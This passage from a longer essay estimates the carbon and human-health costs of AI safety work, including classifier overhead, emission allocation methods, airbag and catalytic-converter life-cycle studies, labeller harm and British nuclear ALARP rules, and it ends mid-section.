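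Google's emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, so these per-prompt figures can go out of date quickly. They also cover only short text exchanges. An AI agent that works on a task for hours could use thousands of times more energy.

### How much of the computing is for safety

Safety work uses computing power in training, in testing before release, and in the filters that run after release. The evidence of this use is best for filters.

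Training on human ratings happens in post-training, which is everything after the initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the Olmo 3 accounts, post-training took 21% of all GPU-hours but only 9% of the GPU-hours in the final runs, because it involves so much trial and error. Morrison, Smith and Strubell do not separate safety from other purposes, so the 21% is a ceiling, and a very high one. Most of it went on reinforcement learning, which they justify by gains in reasoning and in following instructions:

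| Stage of Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, including experiments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training | 4,074,000 | 49% |
| Mid-training and choice of data | 2,481,000 | 30% |
| Learning from example answers | 300,000 | 4% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 67,000 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 17% |

Training a model to refuse would mostly fall under the stages that use example answers and preferences. Together those stages took 4.4% of the GPU-hours, which would mean about 150 tonnes of emissions if emissions were exactly proportional to GPU-hours. Only part of this can have been for safety. My rough guess is the low tens of tonnes, but safety would account for a larger share at a company that includes a safety score in its reinforcement learning.

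The Olmo 3 accounts don't list testing before release separately either, but the electricity used in red-teaming by people can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours to get past a new set of filters. If each attempt used as much electricity as Google's median prompt, together they used about 48 kilowatt-hours. Even at a hundred times that rate, they would have emitted under two tonnes of CO2 on an average grid. For this kind of testing, what the testers have to read and write is a much bigger concern than the electricity. Automated tests, in which models carry out long tasks over and over, could use far more electricity.

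Unlike training and testing, filters require computing for every query. The first version of Anthropic's filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic then replaced the separate checks on messages and answers with a single classifier that read both together. This classifier cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computing by 50%.

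Anthropic reduced the extra computation in two ways. It added a lighter first check, so that the full classifier reads only suspicious exchanges. If the full classifier added 50% to the computation for each exchange it read, and the first check passed on one exchange in a hundred, the full classifier would add 0.5% on average. For the first check, Anthropic used a probe, a small program that looks for signs of harmful content in the internal numerical states the model already produces as it writes. With both changes, Anthropic estimates the overhead at roughly 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, an older model.

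Work elsewhere suggests that other developers could make similar savings. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports tests in which separate safety classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check, while a probe that shared the main model's computation added about 4 milliseconds. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a separate classifier that makes routine decisions in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an earlier one that wrote out its reasoning. These figures measure time, and less time on the same chip usually means less electricity, though not in exact proportion.

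The computing overhead of safety work has not fallen to 1% everywhere. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI uses a model to reason about whether an output breaks its policies, and the model does this repeatedly while images and video are being generated. The 16% is a share of total compute, whereas an overhead is measured against the compute used for everything else. If the 16% refers to the compute for running the product, it is equivalent to an overhead of about 19%, which is close to that of Anthropic's first version.

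The difference between a 1% and a 23.7% overhead is large at scale. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each, on a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. A filter with a 1% overhead would emit about 300 tonnes a year, while one with a 23.7% overhead would emit about 7,200 tonnes, well above the total for developing Olmo 3. Google's 0.24 watt-hour figure may already include some filters, because Elsworth and colleagues count supporting models that classify and route prompts, but they do not list these models separately.

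### Dividing one training run between usefulness and safety

This kind of filter exists for safety, so all of its electricity use counts as an impact of safety work. So does the labelling of passages by Sama's workers for OpenAI's detector. Training on human ratings is harder to classify, because one run makes the model both more useful and safer. Assessors use the term "allocation" for dividing a shared impact, and they face the same problem with a dairy cow that produces both milk and beef.

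Under ISO 14044, the assessor should first try to avoid allocation, either by subdividing the process into parts that each serve one product or by expanding the system to include the other product's function. If neither works, the assessor should divide the impact according to a physical relationship, such as the amount of material each product requires. As a last resort, the assessor should use another relationship, usually economic value.

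Suppose a training run emits 100 tonnes. Training one reward model to score helpfulness emits 15 tonnes, and training another to score safety emits 5. Adjusting the chatbot to do well on both scores then emits the remaining 80.

Subdivision assigns 5 of the 100 tonnes to safety and 15 to usefulness. It can't divide the other 80, because the same computation serves both.

Strict system expansion treats the useful and safe chatbot as one product and assigns it all 100 tonnes of emissions. This doesn't show how much is due to safety. In practice, assessors often subtract instead. If a run for usefulness alone would have emitted 88 tonnes, safety accounts for the other 12. But if a run for safety alone would have emitted 40 tonnes, subtracting in the other direction assigns 40 to safety and 60 to usefulness. The results differ because much of the work serves both aims, and subtraction assigns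 the emissions from that shared work to whichever aim the assessor counts first.

The obvious way to divide the footprint physically is by the amount of text processed. If 20% of the tokens in the main run came from safety prompts, safety gets 16 of the 80 tonnes, plus its own 5, for a total of 21. The developer could count prompts instead. Refusals are short, so safety might account for 30% of the prompts, which would bring its total to 29. Tokens seem the better measure because the amount of computing depends more closely on them. Léobet and colleagues used a physical measure, GPU-hours, to divide Jean Zay's footprint among research projects.

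An economic division depends on what customers will pay. Suppose the finished chatbot earns $100 million, and a version without safety training would earn $60 million because schools and banks would avoid it. Safety then gets 40% of the 80 tonnes, or 32, which brings its total to 37. The rule can't divide the tonnes if nobody would buy the unsafe version, because all the revenue would depend on safety and all of it would also depend on usefulness, since nobody would buy a safe chatbot that was useless.

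| Method | Invented fact it relies on | Tonnes assigned to safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subdivision | Separate records for the two reward models | 5, with 80 unassigned |
| Expansion by subtraction | A run for usefulness alone would emit 88 | 12 |
| Physical share, by tokens | 20% of tokens are for safety | 21 |
| Physical share, by prompts | 30% of prompts are for safety | 29 |
| Economic share | 40% of revenue depends on safety | 37 |

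The ISO order of preference favours 12 tonnes if the developer has good grounds for the figure of 88. It probably won't have them, since nobody trains a second full-size model just to check such a figure, though smaller experiments could give a rough estimate. ISO 14044 also requires a sensitivity analysis when several methods seem applicable, so a careful assessor would report the range from 12 to 37. That threefold range is wide, but the assessment is still useful. By comparison, moving Lucie's training from France to Texas would increase its emissions almost ninefold.

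### Assigning a share or asking what changes

The figures for whole models come from attributional assessment, which assigns a product its share of existing impacts. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate the carbon emissions and metal depletion due to training, including the life cycle of the hardware. A consequential assessment compares what happens if someone makes a decision with what happens if they don't. Subtracting the 88 tonnes was a step toward this kind of assessment.

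The heat from Jean Zay shows how the two kinds of assessment can give different results. The operators pipe about 6,500 megawatt-hours of it a year into a district heating network, enough for about 1,500 new homes. Léobet and colleagues followed an accounting convention that leaves this reuse out of the carbon total. A consequential assessment would have to include what would otherwise have heated the homes. If they would have used gas boilers, running the computer avoids some emissions elsewhere.

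Clean electricity purchases raise the opposite problem. Google can deduct them under an attributional standard, but a purchase reduces emissions only if it leads someone to generate more clean power than they otherwise would. Carbone 4 argues that the current rules do little to speed up decarbonisation. If this is right, the consequential figure for a filter in a Google data centre would be closer to the grid average than to the lower figure Google publishes, and could be higher still if a gas plant met the extra demand.

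A filter can also save computing. Suppose it adds 1% to the computing a chatbot uses but stops one exchange in 200 before the chatbot has written anything. This could save up to 0.5%, which would halve the net increase. But filters that use little computing may encourage developers to run more of them. Fernandez and colleagues describe this kind of rebound for AI in general, where greater efficiency lowers the cost of use and total consumption rises.

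The emissions attributable to safety training depend mostly on what the developer would do without it. If the company would release the chatbot anyway, safety training adds 12 tonnes in the invented example. If the company would cancel the release, safety training also leads to all the emissions from using the chatbot, perhaps 20,000 tonnes a year. Without the release, though, most of those users would presumably turn to a rival. If nine in ten did, and the rival's chatbot was equally efficient, the net increase would be 2,000 tonnes a year. Anyone who counts those 2,000 tonnes against safety work should also count the benefits of the chatbot in its favor, since the release would not have happened without it.

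The result of a consequential assessment also depends on when the decision is made. Before training, the developer can still avoid the 100 tonnes. After training, they have been emitted whether or not the developer releases the model, so a consequential assessment of the release would count the electricity for answering queries and running filters, but not the emissions from training. An attributional assessment would still assign each answer a small share of the 100 tonnes.

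## Comparing the lives a safety device saves with the injuries its production causes

To judge a filter by its consequences, a developer would compare the harm of making and running it with the harm it prevents. In *Does the Production of an Airbag Injure more People*, Baumann, Arvidsson and colleagues (2013) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compared the deaths and injuries along a car airbag's supply chain with those it prevents on the road, and concluded that the airbag is worth making. Economists had already asked a similar question about safety spending in general. A developer could apply either method to AI, though the results would be much less certain.

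### The airbag

Tong and Wang set out the calculation in detail in their master's thesis, *Social LCA case study of Autoliv's driver airbag system* (2011), which preceded the article. They studied a driver's airbag and its electronic control unit, both made by Autoliv. The airbag's six components, such as the cushion and the inflator, come from more than ten countries and regions, and Autoliv assembles them in Sweden. The control unit has five components from ten countries and regions. Tong and Wang looked for harm along this supply chain from toxic emissions, metal mining, electricity generation, and the manufacture of the explosive material that inflates the bag.

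To put deaths, injuries and pollution on one scale, they used the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (severity weight × years of illness)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for complete disability. Someone who dies at 40 but could have expected to reach 70 loses 30 DALYs. Someone who spends three years with an illness of weight 0.1 loses 0.3 DALYs.

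To estimate the benefits, Tong and Wang started from Autoliv's own statement that its products save more than 25,000 lives a year. Seat belts and airbags work together, so Tong and Wang divided the lives saved in proportion to how much each device reduces deaths by itself, 48% for belts and 14% for airbags. By this estimate, airbags save about 5,600 lives a year, or one life for every 12,000 or so airbags. They used the same method to estimate the severe injuries prevented.

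For the harms, they multiplied the weight of each metal in the airbag by the deaths and serious injuries per kilogram in Western Australian mines. They multiplied the electricity used by published death rates for each source of power. The results for one airbag system, converted here from DALYs into ordinary units of time, were:

| Source of benefit or harm | Healthy life saved or lost |
| --- | --- |
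| Deaths prevented on the road | 19 hours saved |
| Severe injuries prevented on the road | 3.6 days saved |
| Electricity generation | 22 minutes lost |
| Mining | 10 seconds lost |
| Making the explosive material | None |
| Toxic emissions | 2.1 years "potentially" lost, left out of the total |

*A method for human health impact assessment in social LCA* (Arvidsson, Hildenbrand and colleagues, 2016) gives the final published figures. Production causes the loss of about 42 minutes of healthy life per airbag, and use saves about three and a half days, more than 100 times as much.

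About four-fifths of the benefit in the thesis depends on one assumption. Tong and Wang had no average figures for severe traffic injuries, so they treated every one as a spinal cord injury with a weight of 0.725 lasting 36 years. That is surely too high, but if the average severe injury were only a tenth as bad, the airbag would still save 28 hours, about 40 times as many as its production takes away. They also divided all the lives saved by only 80% of the airbags sold, which inflates the benefit by a quarter, but neither problem threatens the conclusion.

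The figures for harm have gaps too. Mines elsewhere may be more dangerous than Australian ones, though even if they were a hundred times as dangerous, that would add only 17 minutes. The electricity figures cover deaths but not injuries. At the American plant that makes the explosive material, workers filed 227 claims in 2010, but none involved a death or a serious injury that kept someone off work, so the plant's harm was counted as zero. A similar rule would leave out most of the distress among labellers, since much of it falls short of a diagnosis.

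Toxic emissions nearly reversed the result. The inventory that Tong and Wang took from earlier theses listed 1.6 grams of dioxin per control unit, from making its screws and resistors. This came to 2.1 DALYs, roughly 180 times the airbag's benefit. That figure is almost certainly wrong. Autoliv sold about 30 million frontal airbags in 2010, which at that rate would have meant nearly 50 tonnes of dioxin, whose tolerable daily dose is a few trillionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. In the published study, toxic emissions accounted for only about 20 minutes of lost healthy life. The conclusion is therefore probably right, but leaving a doubtful figure out of the total was risky when it alone could change the answer. Correcting the figure, or giving the total with and without it, would have been better.

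The other gap is waste disposal, which the researchers left out. Arvidsson and colleagues calculate that burning the electronics would cancel the whole benefit if it released about 10 milligrams of dioxin per airbag.

Airbags also kill some people directly. By July 2003, American regulators had confirmed 231 deaths, mostly of children, from airbags that inflated in crashes those people would otherwise have survived, according to Science Serving Society, a website about road safety. Regulators can find these deployment harms in crash records, but not the miners or power workers harmed by airbag production.

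### Catalytic converters, gold and the choice of what to count

The airbag study is an example of social life-cycle assessment, which follows the same four stages as the environmental kind but measures effects on people. ISO (2024) published a standard for it, ISO 14075. There are two main approaches, and Sureau describes the use of cause-and-effect chains as one of the main differences between them. Some assessors use these chains to try to trace an activity to the harm it does, as Tong and Wang did, while others usually score conditions against a benchmark, for example by comparing wages with the legal minimum. Fairwork's scores for Sama are closer to the second approach.

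Scores are easier to produce, but nobody can subtract a wage score from a number of lives saved. Baumann and colleagues also argue that a social indicator has to mean the same thing everywhere along the supply chain. An extra hour of work might be welcome in one place and harmful in another, whereas a lost year of healthy life is bad anywhere. But DALYs require a known chain of cause and effect, and nobody has established one for many social harms. Petti, D'Eusanio and Tragnone (2025), in *Finally, an international standard on social life cycle assessment*, hope that the new standard will help researchers develop these chains.

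The next product the Chalmers group studied gave a less comfortable answer. A catalytic converter removes poisonous gases from a car's exhaust, using platinum and related metals. Islam (2015), in *Does a catalytic converter cause more loss of lives than it saves?*, counted more kinds of harm than the airbag study had, including climate change, smog and workplace injuries throughout the supply chain. He converted the pollution into DALYs with a standard method, ReCiPe, which offers three views of how far into the future to count. For a converter that lasts 160,000 kilometres, the results were:

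| How far ahead the assessor counts harm | Days of healthy life saved | Days lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short term | about 6 | 0.6 |
| Up to 100 years (the default) | 5.5 | about 1 |
| Without limit | 4.5 | 11 |

Whether the converter does more good than harm depends mainly on the time frame, and choosing one is as much a moral decision as a scientific one. Better recycling of the metals cuts the loss from 11 days to about 7, which is still more than the converter saves. Mining the metals causes around 80% of the harm, and most of that harm reaches the general public through pollution, while injuries at work are a small part of it.

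In Islam's study, the gains go to people in Sweden, where the car is driven, and much of the loss falls on people in South Africa and Russia. Arvidsson and colleagues call such a product a "health exporter" and recommend reporting each group's gains and losses separately, because a favourable total can hide a heavy loss in one place. A filter made by labellers in Kenya for users in Europe could easily be a health exporter too.

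The third study, on gold rings, shows how much the result can depend on what the assessor treats as a cause. Gold helped to finance the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which by one estimate killed 5.4 million people. The study attributed all the deaths to the country's minerals and assigned 7% of them to gold, based on its share of the minerals' economic value. By this method, a ring of Congolese gold accounts for about 0.4 DALYs, or nearly five months of healthy life lost, and 99% of that comes from the war. A ring of Swedish gold accounts for about an hour. Blaming minerals for the entire war overstates their role, but even if only 1% of the deaths were attributed to them, the war would remain the largest part of the ring's total.

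Labelling has a milder version of this problem. If a labeller becomes depressed after her contract ends, an assessor has to decide whether the cause was the text she read, the loss of her income, or both. The assessor also has to decide whether to count harm from the lost income against the developer's filter.

### The injuries that safety spending causes

Tracing the supply chain of each product takes a lot of work. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1994), in *The Fatality and Injury Costs of Expenditures*, used a shortcut that covers a whole economy. They started from the fact that all production injures some workers, including the production of safety equipment. If a law requires factories to install pollution scrubbers, some workers will get hurt making the scrubbers and the steel that goes into them.

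They used input-output analysis, which records how much each industry buys from every other. Three formulas do the work:

z = Xy

r = c/z

a = r′X

Here y is a list of what each industry sells to final customers. X is a table of the output required from every industry to deliver one dollar's worth of each final product, counting the suppliers' suppliers as well. Multiplying them gives z, each industry's total output. Next, c is the number of injuries in each industry, and dividing it by that industry's total output gives r, the injuries per dollar produced. Finally, a adds up the injuries behind one dollar of each final product, wherever they happen. (The mark on r′ only means that the list is written as a row so that it can multiply the table.)

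Suppose a $100 million order for scrubbers requires $50 million of steel and no other outside supplies. If scrubber factories have one injury for every $5 million of output and steel mills have one for every $2 million, the order causes 20 injuries in the factories and 25 in the mills. Official injury rates for scrubber makers would include only the 20 factory injuries.

Using American data from various years between 1980 and 1990, Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that in most industries, every $1 million to $3 million of spending causes one injury serious enough for a worker to miss a day of work. Spending causes one death per $465 million in agriculture and one per $5.9 billion in finance and property. The researchers valued each injury at $50,000 and each death at $5 million, based on the extra pay workers receive for taking risks. At these values, harm to workers came to roughly 3–4% of spending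 in general, and injuries made up more of it than deaths.

They wanted regulators to use risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a measure removes with the risks it creates and leaves money out. They thought a full comparison of costs and benefits was better, but some American safety laws did not allow one. They thought regulators should at least check that a rule prevents more harm than it causes.

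In their example, a program costs $2 billion and saves 100 lives, or $20 million per life. If 10 workers die as a result of the spending, the program saves a net 90 lives, and the cost per life rises to $22.2 million. The 10 deaths are illustrative. By their own tables, $2 billion of construction would cause nearly 1,400 injuries and about three deaths, and those deaths would raise the cost per life to only $20.6 million.

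For most safety programs, counting the harm to workers changes the result only slightly. It matters most for programs that cost a lot and achieve little. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that some regulations prevented fewer deaths and injuries per million dollars than a million dollars of spending causes.

Their figures would badly underestimate the harm to labellers. The closest industry in the tables is probably business services, with one injury for every $4.5 million. A thousand labellers who earn $200 a month, roughly the figure in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey, cost $2.4 million a year in wages. That rate implies about half an injury a year among the labellers and their suppliers combined, or fewer than three if the contract price were five times the wages.

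The method assigns a certain amount of harm to each dollar spent, so the same work looks safer when it pays less. It also relies on official statistics, which undercount illness, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge, because its causes are hard to establish and it may take a long time to appear. The method is better suited to what a developer spends on buildings and hardware.

Spending can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since people with less money spend less on their health. Viscusi's *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994) calculates the spending that causes one death as the value of a life divided by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. A value of $5 million and a share of 10% would give $50 million. Broughel and Viscusi's *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021) puts the 2019 figure between about $83 million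 and $133 million. According to The Regulatory Review's *Efficient Risk Regulations Do Not Increase Risks* (2020), a safety policy can backfire when its costs far exceed its benefits, for example at over $100 million per life saved.

By those estimates, a developer that spent $100 million on safety would cause about one death. But the estimates are for society as a whole, and the investors who pay for AI safety are presumably richer than average and less likely to go without medical care.

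### Do wages already pay for the risk?

Many economists would object to adding workers' injuries to the cost of a program. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and they pass the extra pay on in their prices. The $2 billion in the example therefore already includes payment for the risk, so also subtracting the 10 deaths counts the same harm twice.

This is partly true of labelling. Perrigo reported that Sama's labellers received a bonus of around $70 a month because of the explicit material. OpenAI's bill presumably covered the bonus.

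Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that wages include some payment for risk, but give three reasons why it may be too small. The first is that workers tend to underestimate very high risks and overestimate very low ones, so the most dangerous jobs pay too little extra. This applies strongly to labelling and moderation. Some African moderators didn't know what job they were applying for, and people don't demand extra pay for risks they don't know about. Secrecy agreements also stop former workers from warning new ones. The argument is weaker for a labeller who has done the job for six months and signs up again, though she still may not know how she will feel a year later.

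The second reason is that other people bear part of the cost. When an American worker falls ill, insurers and the state pay many of the bills, so he asks for less extra pay than the illness costs, and his employer seldom makes up the difference. This reason applies less to a labeller without health insurance or sick pay. She and her family bear most of the cost, so she has a strong reason to demand more.

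A labeller may not be able to get extra pay for the risk. Most of the labellers in WageIndicator's survey earned too little to cover their costs, and people that short of money will take a risk for very little. Viscusi and Zeckhauser mention that studies of poorer workers tend to find a lower value of life, measured by the pay those workers accept. A small bonus may therefore reflect how badly a labeller needs the money more than how dangerous the work is. This seems a stronger reply to the wage objection than the one about insurance.

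Their third reason is that the rest of society cares more about workers' health than their incomes. People who would not send a coal miner money may still want him to have healthy lungs. The public reaction to the Sama story suggests that many people feel the same about labellers. This would justify counting the harm even when a labeller understood the risk and was happy with the pay. But it doesn't settle how much extra weight the harm should get, and acting on this concern can hurt the workers it is meant to help. If a developer moves the work elsewhere to improve its figures, the original labellers lose their jobs.

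The objection therefore only partly succeeds. It is strongest for a salaried red-teamer who knows what the work involves and could easily find another job, and weakest for someone whose recruiter misled her.

Where wages compensate workers for some of the risk, the assessor can correct for it. In the $2 billion example, Viscusi and Zeckhauser suppose that the workers received $5 million in extra pay for each expected death, or $50 million in all. Subtracting this leaves $1.95 billion for 90 lives, which lowers the cost per life from $22.2 million to $21.7 million. A pure risk-risk analysis needs no correction, because wages aren't part of it and so can't be counted twice.

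### An illustrative total for an AI filter

The following numbers are invented, though not wildly. Suppose that 1,000 labellers read disturbing text to train a filter, and that 10% of them develop an illness they would not otherwise have had. The illness has a weight of 0.1 and lasts three years. The harm is then:

1,000 × 10% × 0.1 × 3 = 30 DALYs

The 10% is close to the gap in PTSD that Gauthier and colleagues found when they gave a questionnaire to a small American sample. The weight is in the range for milder mental illness. In the Global Burden of Disease study, the usual source for such weights, mild depression has a weight of 0.145, and anxiety disorders have weights of 0.03 when mild, 0.133 when moderate and 0.523 when severe. The three years are a guess.

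Suppose also that training and running the filter emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2. These emissions cause about 0.9 DALYs on the default view in a later version of ReCiPe, which brings the total to about 31. The emissions cause about 0.1 DALYs on the short-term view and about 12 on the unlimited view.

Adding the two figures is a little awkward because the 30 DALYs represent illnesses that a doctor could in principle diagnose, while the other figure comes from a model of how warming will affect people over decades. *Assessing burden of disease as Disability Adjusted Life Years* (Kobayashi, Peters and colleagues, 2015) examines whether DALYs from life-cycle assessment can be compatible with those from risk assessment. The safest course is to show the two figures side by side before adding them.

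Here the harm to labellers is about 30 times the harm from carbon emissions, but heavy use could change that. On the earlier assumptions about electricity, a filter that adds 23.7% to the computing for a billion prompts a day would emit about 7,200 tonnes a year. Those emissions would cause nearly 7 DALYs of harm each year, so their total harm would exceed the harm to labellers during the fifth year. On the unlimited view, this would take about four months.

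The bonus that Sama paid would come to $840,000 for 1,000 labellers over a year, or $28,000 for each DALY in the example. An assessor who valued a DALY at $100,000 would put the harm to labellers at $3 million, or $2.16 million after subtracting the bonus to avoid double counting.

Some of that pay might also improve the health of labellers and their families. In *Social Impacts in Product Life Cycles*, Norris (2006) used a simple model in which economic development from production has a large effect on health, but noted that the model ignores how development differs from place to place. Arvidsson and colleagues cite several conditions for counting such gains, including that the industry makes up a notable share of national income and lasts long enough to have an effect. A single labelling contract would meet neither condition, so the example leaves these gains out.

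To justify 31 DALYs of harm, the filter has to prevent at least 31 DALYs among users and other people. Preventing the suicide of one 39-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 70 would be enough. So would sparing 1,240 users three months of illness with a disability weight of 0.1. If the chatbot has 100 million users, 1,240 is about one user in 80,000, and 31 DALYs is about ten seconds of healthy life per user.

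Each new airbag requires more metal and electricity, so the harm grows with the number sold. Labellers for a filter, by contrast, do their work once, and the same labels can protect a thousand users or a billion. The harm to labellers is therefore easiest to justify for very popular products and hardest for small ones, unless small developers share labels.

Every number in the total is uncertain. The table varies one input at a time over a tenfold range and keeps the others as they were:

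| Input | Range | Total, in DALYs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of labellers | 300 to 3,000 | 10 to 91 |
| Extra illness | 3% to 30% | 10 to 91 |
| Severity weight | 0.03 to 0.3 | 10 to 91 |
| Duration | 1 to 10 years | 11 to 101 |
| CO2 emitted | 300 to 3,000 tonnes | 30 to 33 |
| DALYs per 1,000 tonnes of CO2 | 0.3 to 3 | 30 to 33 |

The total would be 0.4 DALYs if all six inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, and about 2,700 if all were at the top. Errors in different inputs will usually partly cancel. If the four inputs for labellers vary independently, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the harm to labellers has a 95% chance of being between about 2 and 360 DALYs. A developer could narrow this range considerably by finding out how many labellers it used and paying for a proper study of their health.

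The harm averted is much harder to estimate. Suppose that without the filter one user in 100,000 would suffer harm to their mental health each year, that the filter prevents half of these cases, and that each case amounts to 0.1 DALYs. With 100 million users, the filter would avert 50 DALYs a year and make up for the harm of producing it within a year. If the rate were one user in a million, the filter would avert only 5 DALYs a year and take more than six years to make up for that harm. If it were one in 10,000, the filter would avert 500 DALYs a year and take about three weeks.

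Tong and Wang could use decades of crash records to estimate how much an airbag reduces deaths. An AI developer has no such records for a chatbot's filter. To estimate the harm the filter prevents, the developer would have to know what people would have done with an unfiltered chatbot, whether they would have found the same text elsewhere, and how much worse off that text would have made them.

The range is even wider for filters against catastrophes. Suppose a filter reduces the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people from one in a million to one in ten million, the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If each person killed loses 30 years of life, the filter averts 0.027 DALYs a year, less than a thousandth of the harm of making it. If the event would kill ten million people, the same change in probability averts 270 DALYs a year. Reasonable people could disagree about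 the size of the event by that factor of 10,000, and about its probability by even more.

A developer doesn't always need this estimate. If two ways of making a filter work equally well, they avert the same harm, and only the process harm differs. If rotating labellers onto other work halved their rate of illness without making the labels worse, it would avert 15 DALYs however much the filter helps users.

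## What safety cases count in the nuclear industry

Even simple measures such as rotating labellers cost money, so a developer needs a rule for how much to spend on preventing 15 DALYs of harm. British nuclear regulation has such a rule, and operators must show in their safety cases that they have followed it. The rule protects the people who build, run and dismantle a plant as well as the public outside. Before anyone builds the first reactor of a new design, a minister must also decide whether its benefits outweigh the harm to health. Together, the rule and the decision cover a lot of process harm within Britain, but they are much less reliable when the harm falls on another company's workers or happens abroad.

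### The ALARP test

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risks to their employees, and to everyone else, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that the risk must be ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which means much the same. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces this duty on nuclear sites. Its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, explains how to judge whether an operator has met the duty.

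The operator starts from the present situation and asks what more it could do to reduce the risk. For familiar hazards, it can usually follow "relevant good practice", meaning controls that regulators already accept in similar circumstances. If the hazard is new or unusually dangerous, the operator must also consider measures beyond good practice. It weighs the risk that each measure would remove against the sacrifice in money, time and trouble, and may refuse the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test comes from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. An operator can't refuse a measure on the grounds that it can't afford it, because ONR holds every company to the same standard whatever its size or resources.

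The courts have never said how much disproportion is "gross", and ONR treats the question mainly as one of judgement. For operators who want to use numbers, it cites factors that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher. The operator may then refuse a measure only if:

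cost of the measure > factor × value of the harm it would prevent

Suppose 50 workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a fall, and a guard rail would halve that chance for 20 years. On average the rail would prevent 0.05 deaths. If the operator values the prevention of a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. Here is how much the operator would have to be willing to pay for that benefit:

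| People at risk | Factor | Operator may refuse if the cost is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 3 | £300,000 |
| Public, low risk | 2 | £200,000 |
| Public, higher risk | 10 | £1 million |

A rail that cost £250,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would still have to install it at the top of Locke's range for workers.

In the same calculation for labellers, rotation would prevent $1.5 million of harm if a DALY is worth $100,000. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to spend up to $4.5 million on rotation, which is nearly two years' wages for 1,000 labellers on $200 a month. A developer would find it very hard to show that rotation cost too much. The factor matters less here than the decision to include labellers in the calculation.

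A risk can pass the ALARP test and still be unacceptable. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) separately classes a yearly risk of death from a radiation accident as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, both for people on the site and for people outside it. These levels are mostly policy rather than law, but the limits on workers' radiation doses are legally binding. If a risk stays above the upper level because nothing practicable would reduce it, ONR considers shutting down the plant.

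So nuclear regulators mostly require operators to control process harm as a condition of approval, rather than simply subtracting the harm from the benefits. The benefits of electricity hardly enter the ALARP test, and only indirectly, for example as the profit an operator would lose by closing a plant to install a safety measure.

### Builders, maintenance workers and demolition crews

ONR expects an operator to consider nuclear, radiological and conventional risks together, over the short and long term, for different groups of workers and for the public. Conventional risks are those found at any industrial site, such as falls and asbestos. The operator also has to consider whether a safety measure creates new risks. ONR's example is a safety system that activates when it shouldn't. Another example could be an extra valve that makes a leak less likely but requires someone to enter a radioactive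 area every month to inspect it.

The nuclear system also counts harm to construction workers. Regulations from 2015 require companies to reduce the risks of building work, starting at the design stage. Building work is probably the nuclear system's closest parallel to labelling, because most of the builders will have left before the plant starts up. The law protects them even though their injuries have no bearing on whether the finished reactor is safe to run.

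The nuclear industry counts harms stage by stage. The conditions of a nuclear site licence require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission at key points in a project. Regulators can therefore deal with the risk of injury to builders while there is still time to reduce it, instead of having to include it in the safety case for the running reactor. AI developers usually write a safety case for a model they are about to release, when most of the data labelling is over.

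The hardest cases arise when making a site safer in the long run makes it more dangerous for a while. Some facilities from Britain's early nuclear programmes hold waste in conditions unsuitable for long-term storage. Removing the waste temporarily raises the risk to workers and the public. But if it stays, the building keeps decaying, so the risk slowly rises and the options for dealing with it become fewer and more complex.

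Suppose that leaving the waste alone carries a 0.1% chance per year of a serious leak, and that removing it takes three years, with a 0.5% chance per year. Over those three years, removing the waste is five times as dangerous as leaving it (1.5% against 0.3%). Over 30 years, removing it is half as dangerous (1.5% against about 3%), even if the building doesn't get any worse.

ONR judges such work over the whole period. It may temporarily allow a risk above its usual upper level, but never above a legal limit, such as the 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) that a worker may receive in a year. The operator can't justify the increase just by its brevity, and must keep it as small and as short as is reasonably practicable. Once most of the radioactive material has gone, the main risks to workers become more ordinary ones, such as asbestos and demolition.

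Like labellers, these workers take on a risk now so that other people will be safer later. But nuclear workers have a legal dose limit, and their employers monitor their exposure. Labellers have no equivalent limit on abusive text, and setting one would be difficult because the evidence on moderators' hours suggests no obvious threshold.

Safety cases normally use cautious assumptions, which exaggerate the danger if they are wrong. When short-term and long-term risks compete, ONR recommends using best estimates instead and testing how much the answer depends on them. This seems right, because no assumption is cautious for everyone when there are people at risk on both sides. Exaggerating the danger of removing waste, for example, favours leaving it in a decaying building. A developer training a filter would have the same difficulty. If it assumed the worst about labellers' health, it might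 train a weaker filter, and if it assumed the worst about harm to users, it might expose more labellers than necessary.

### Where an operator's responsibility ends

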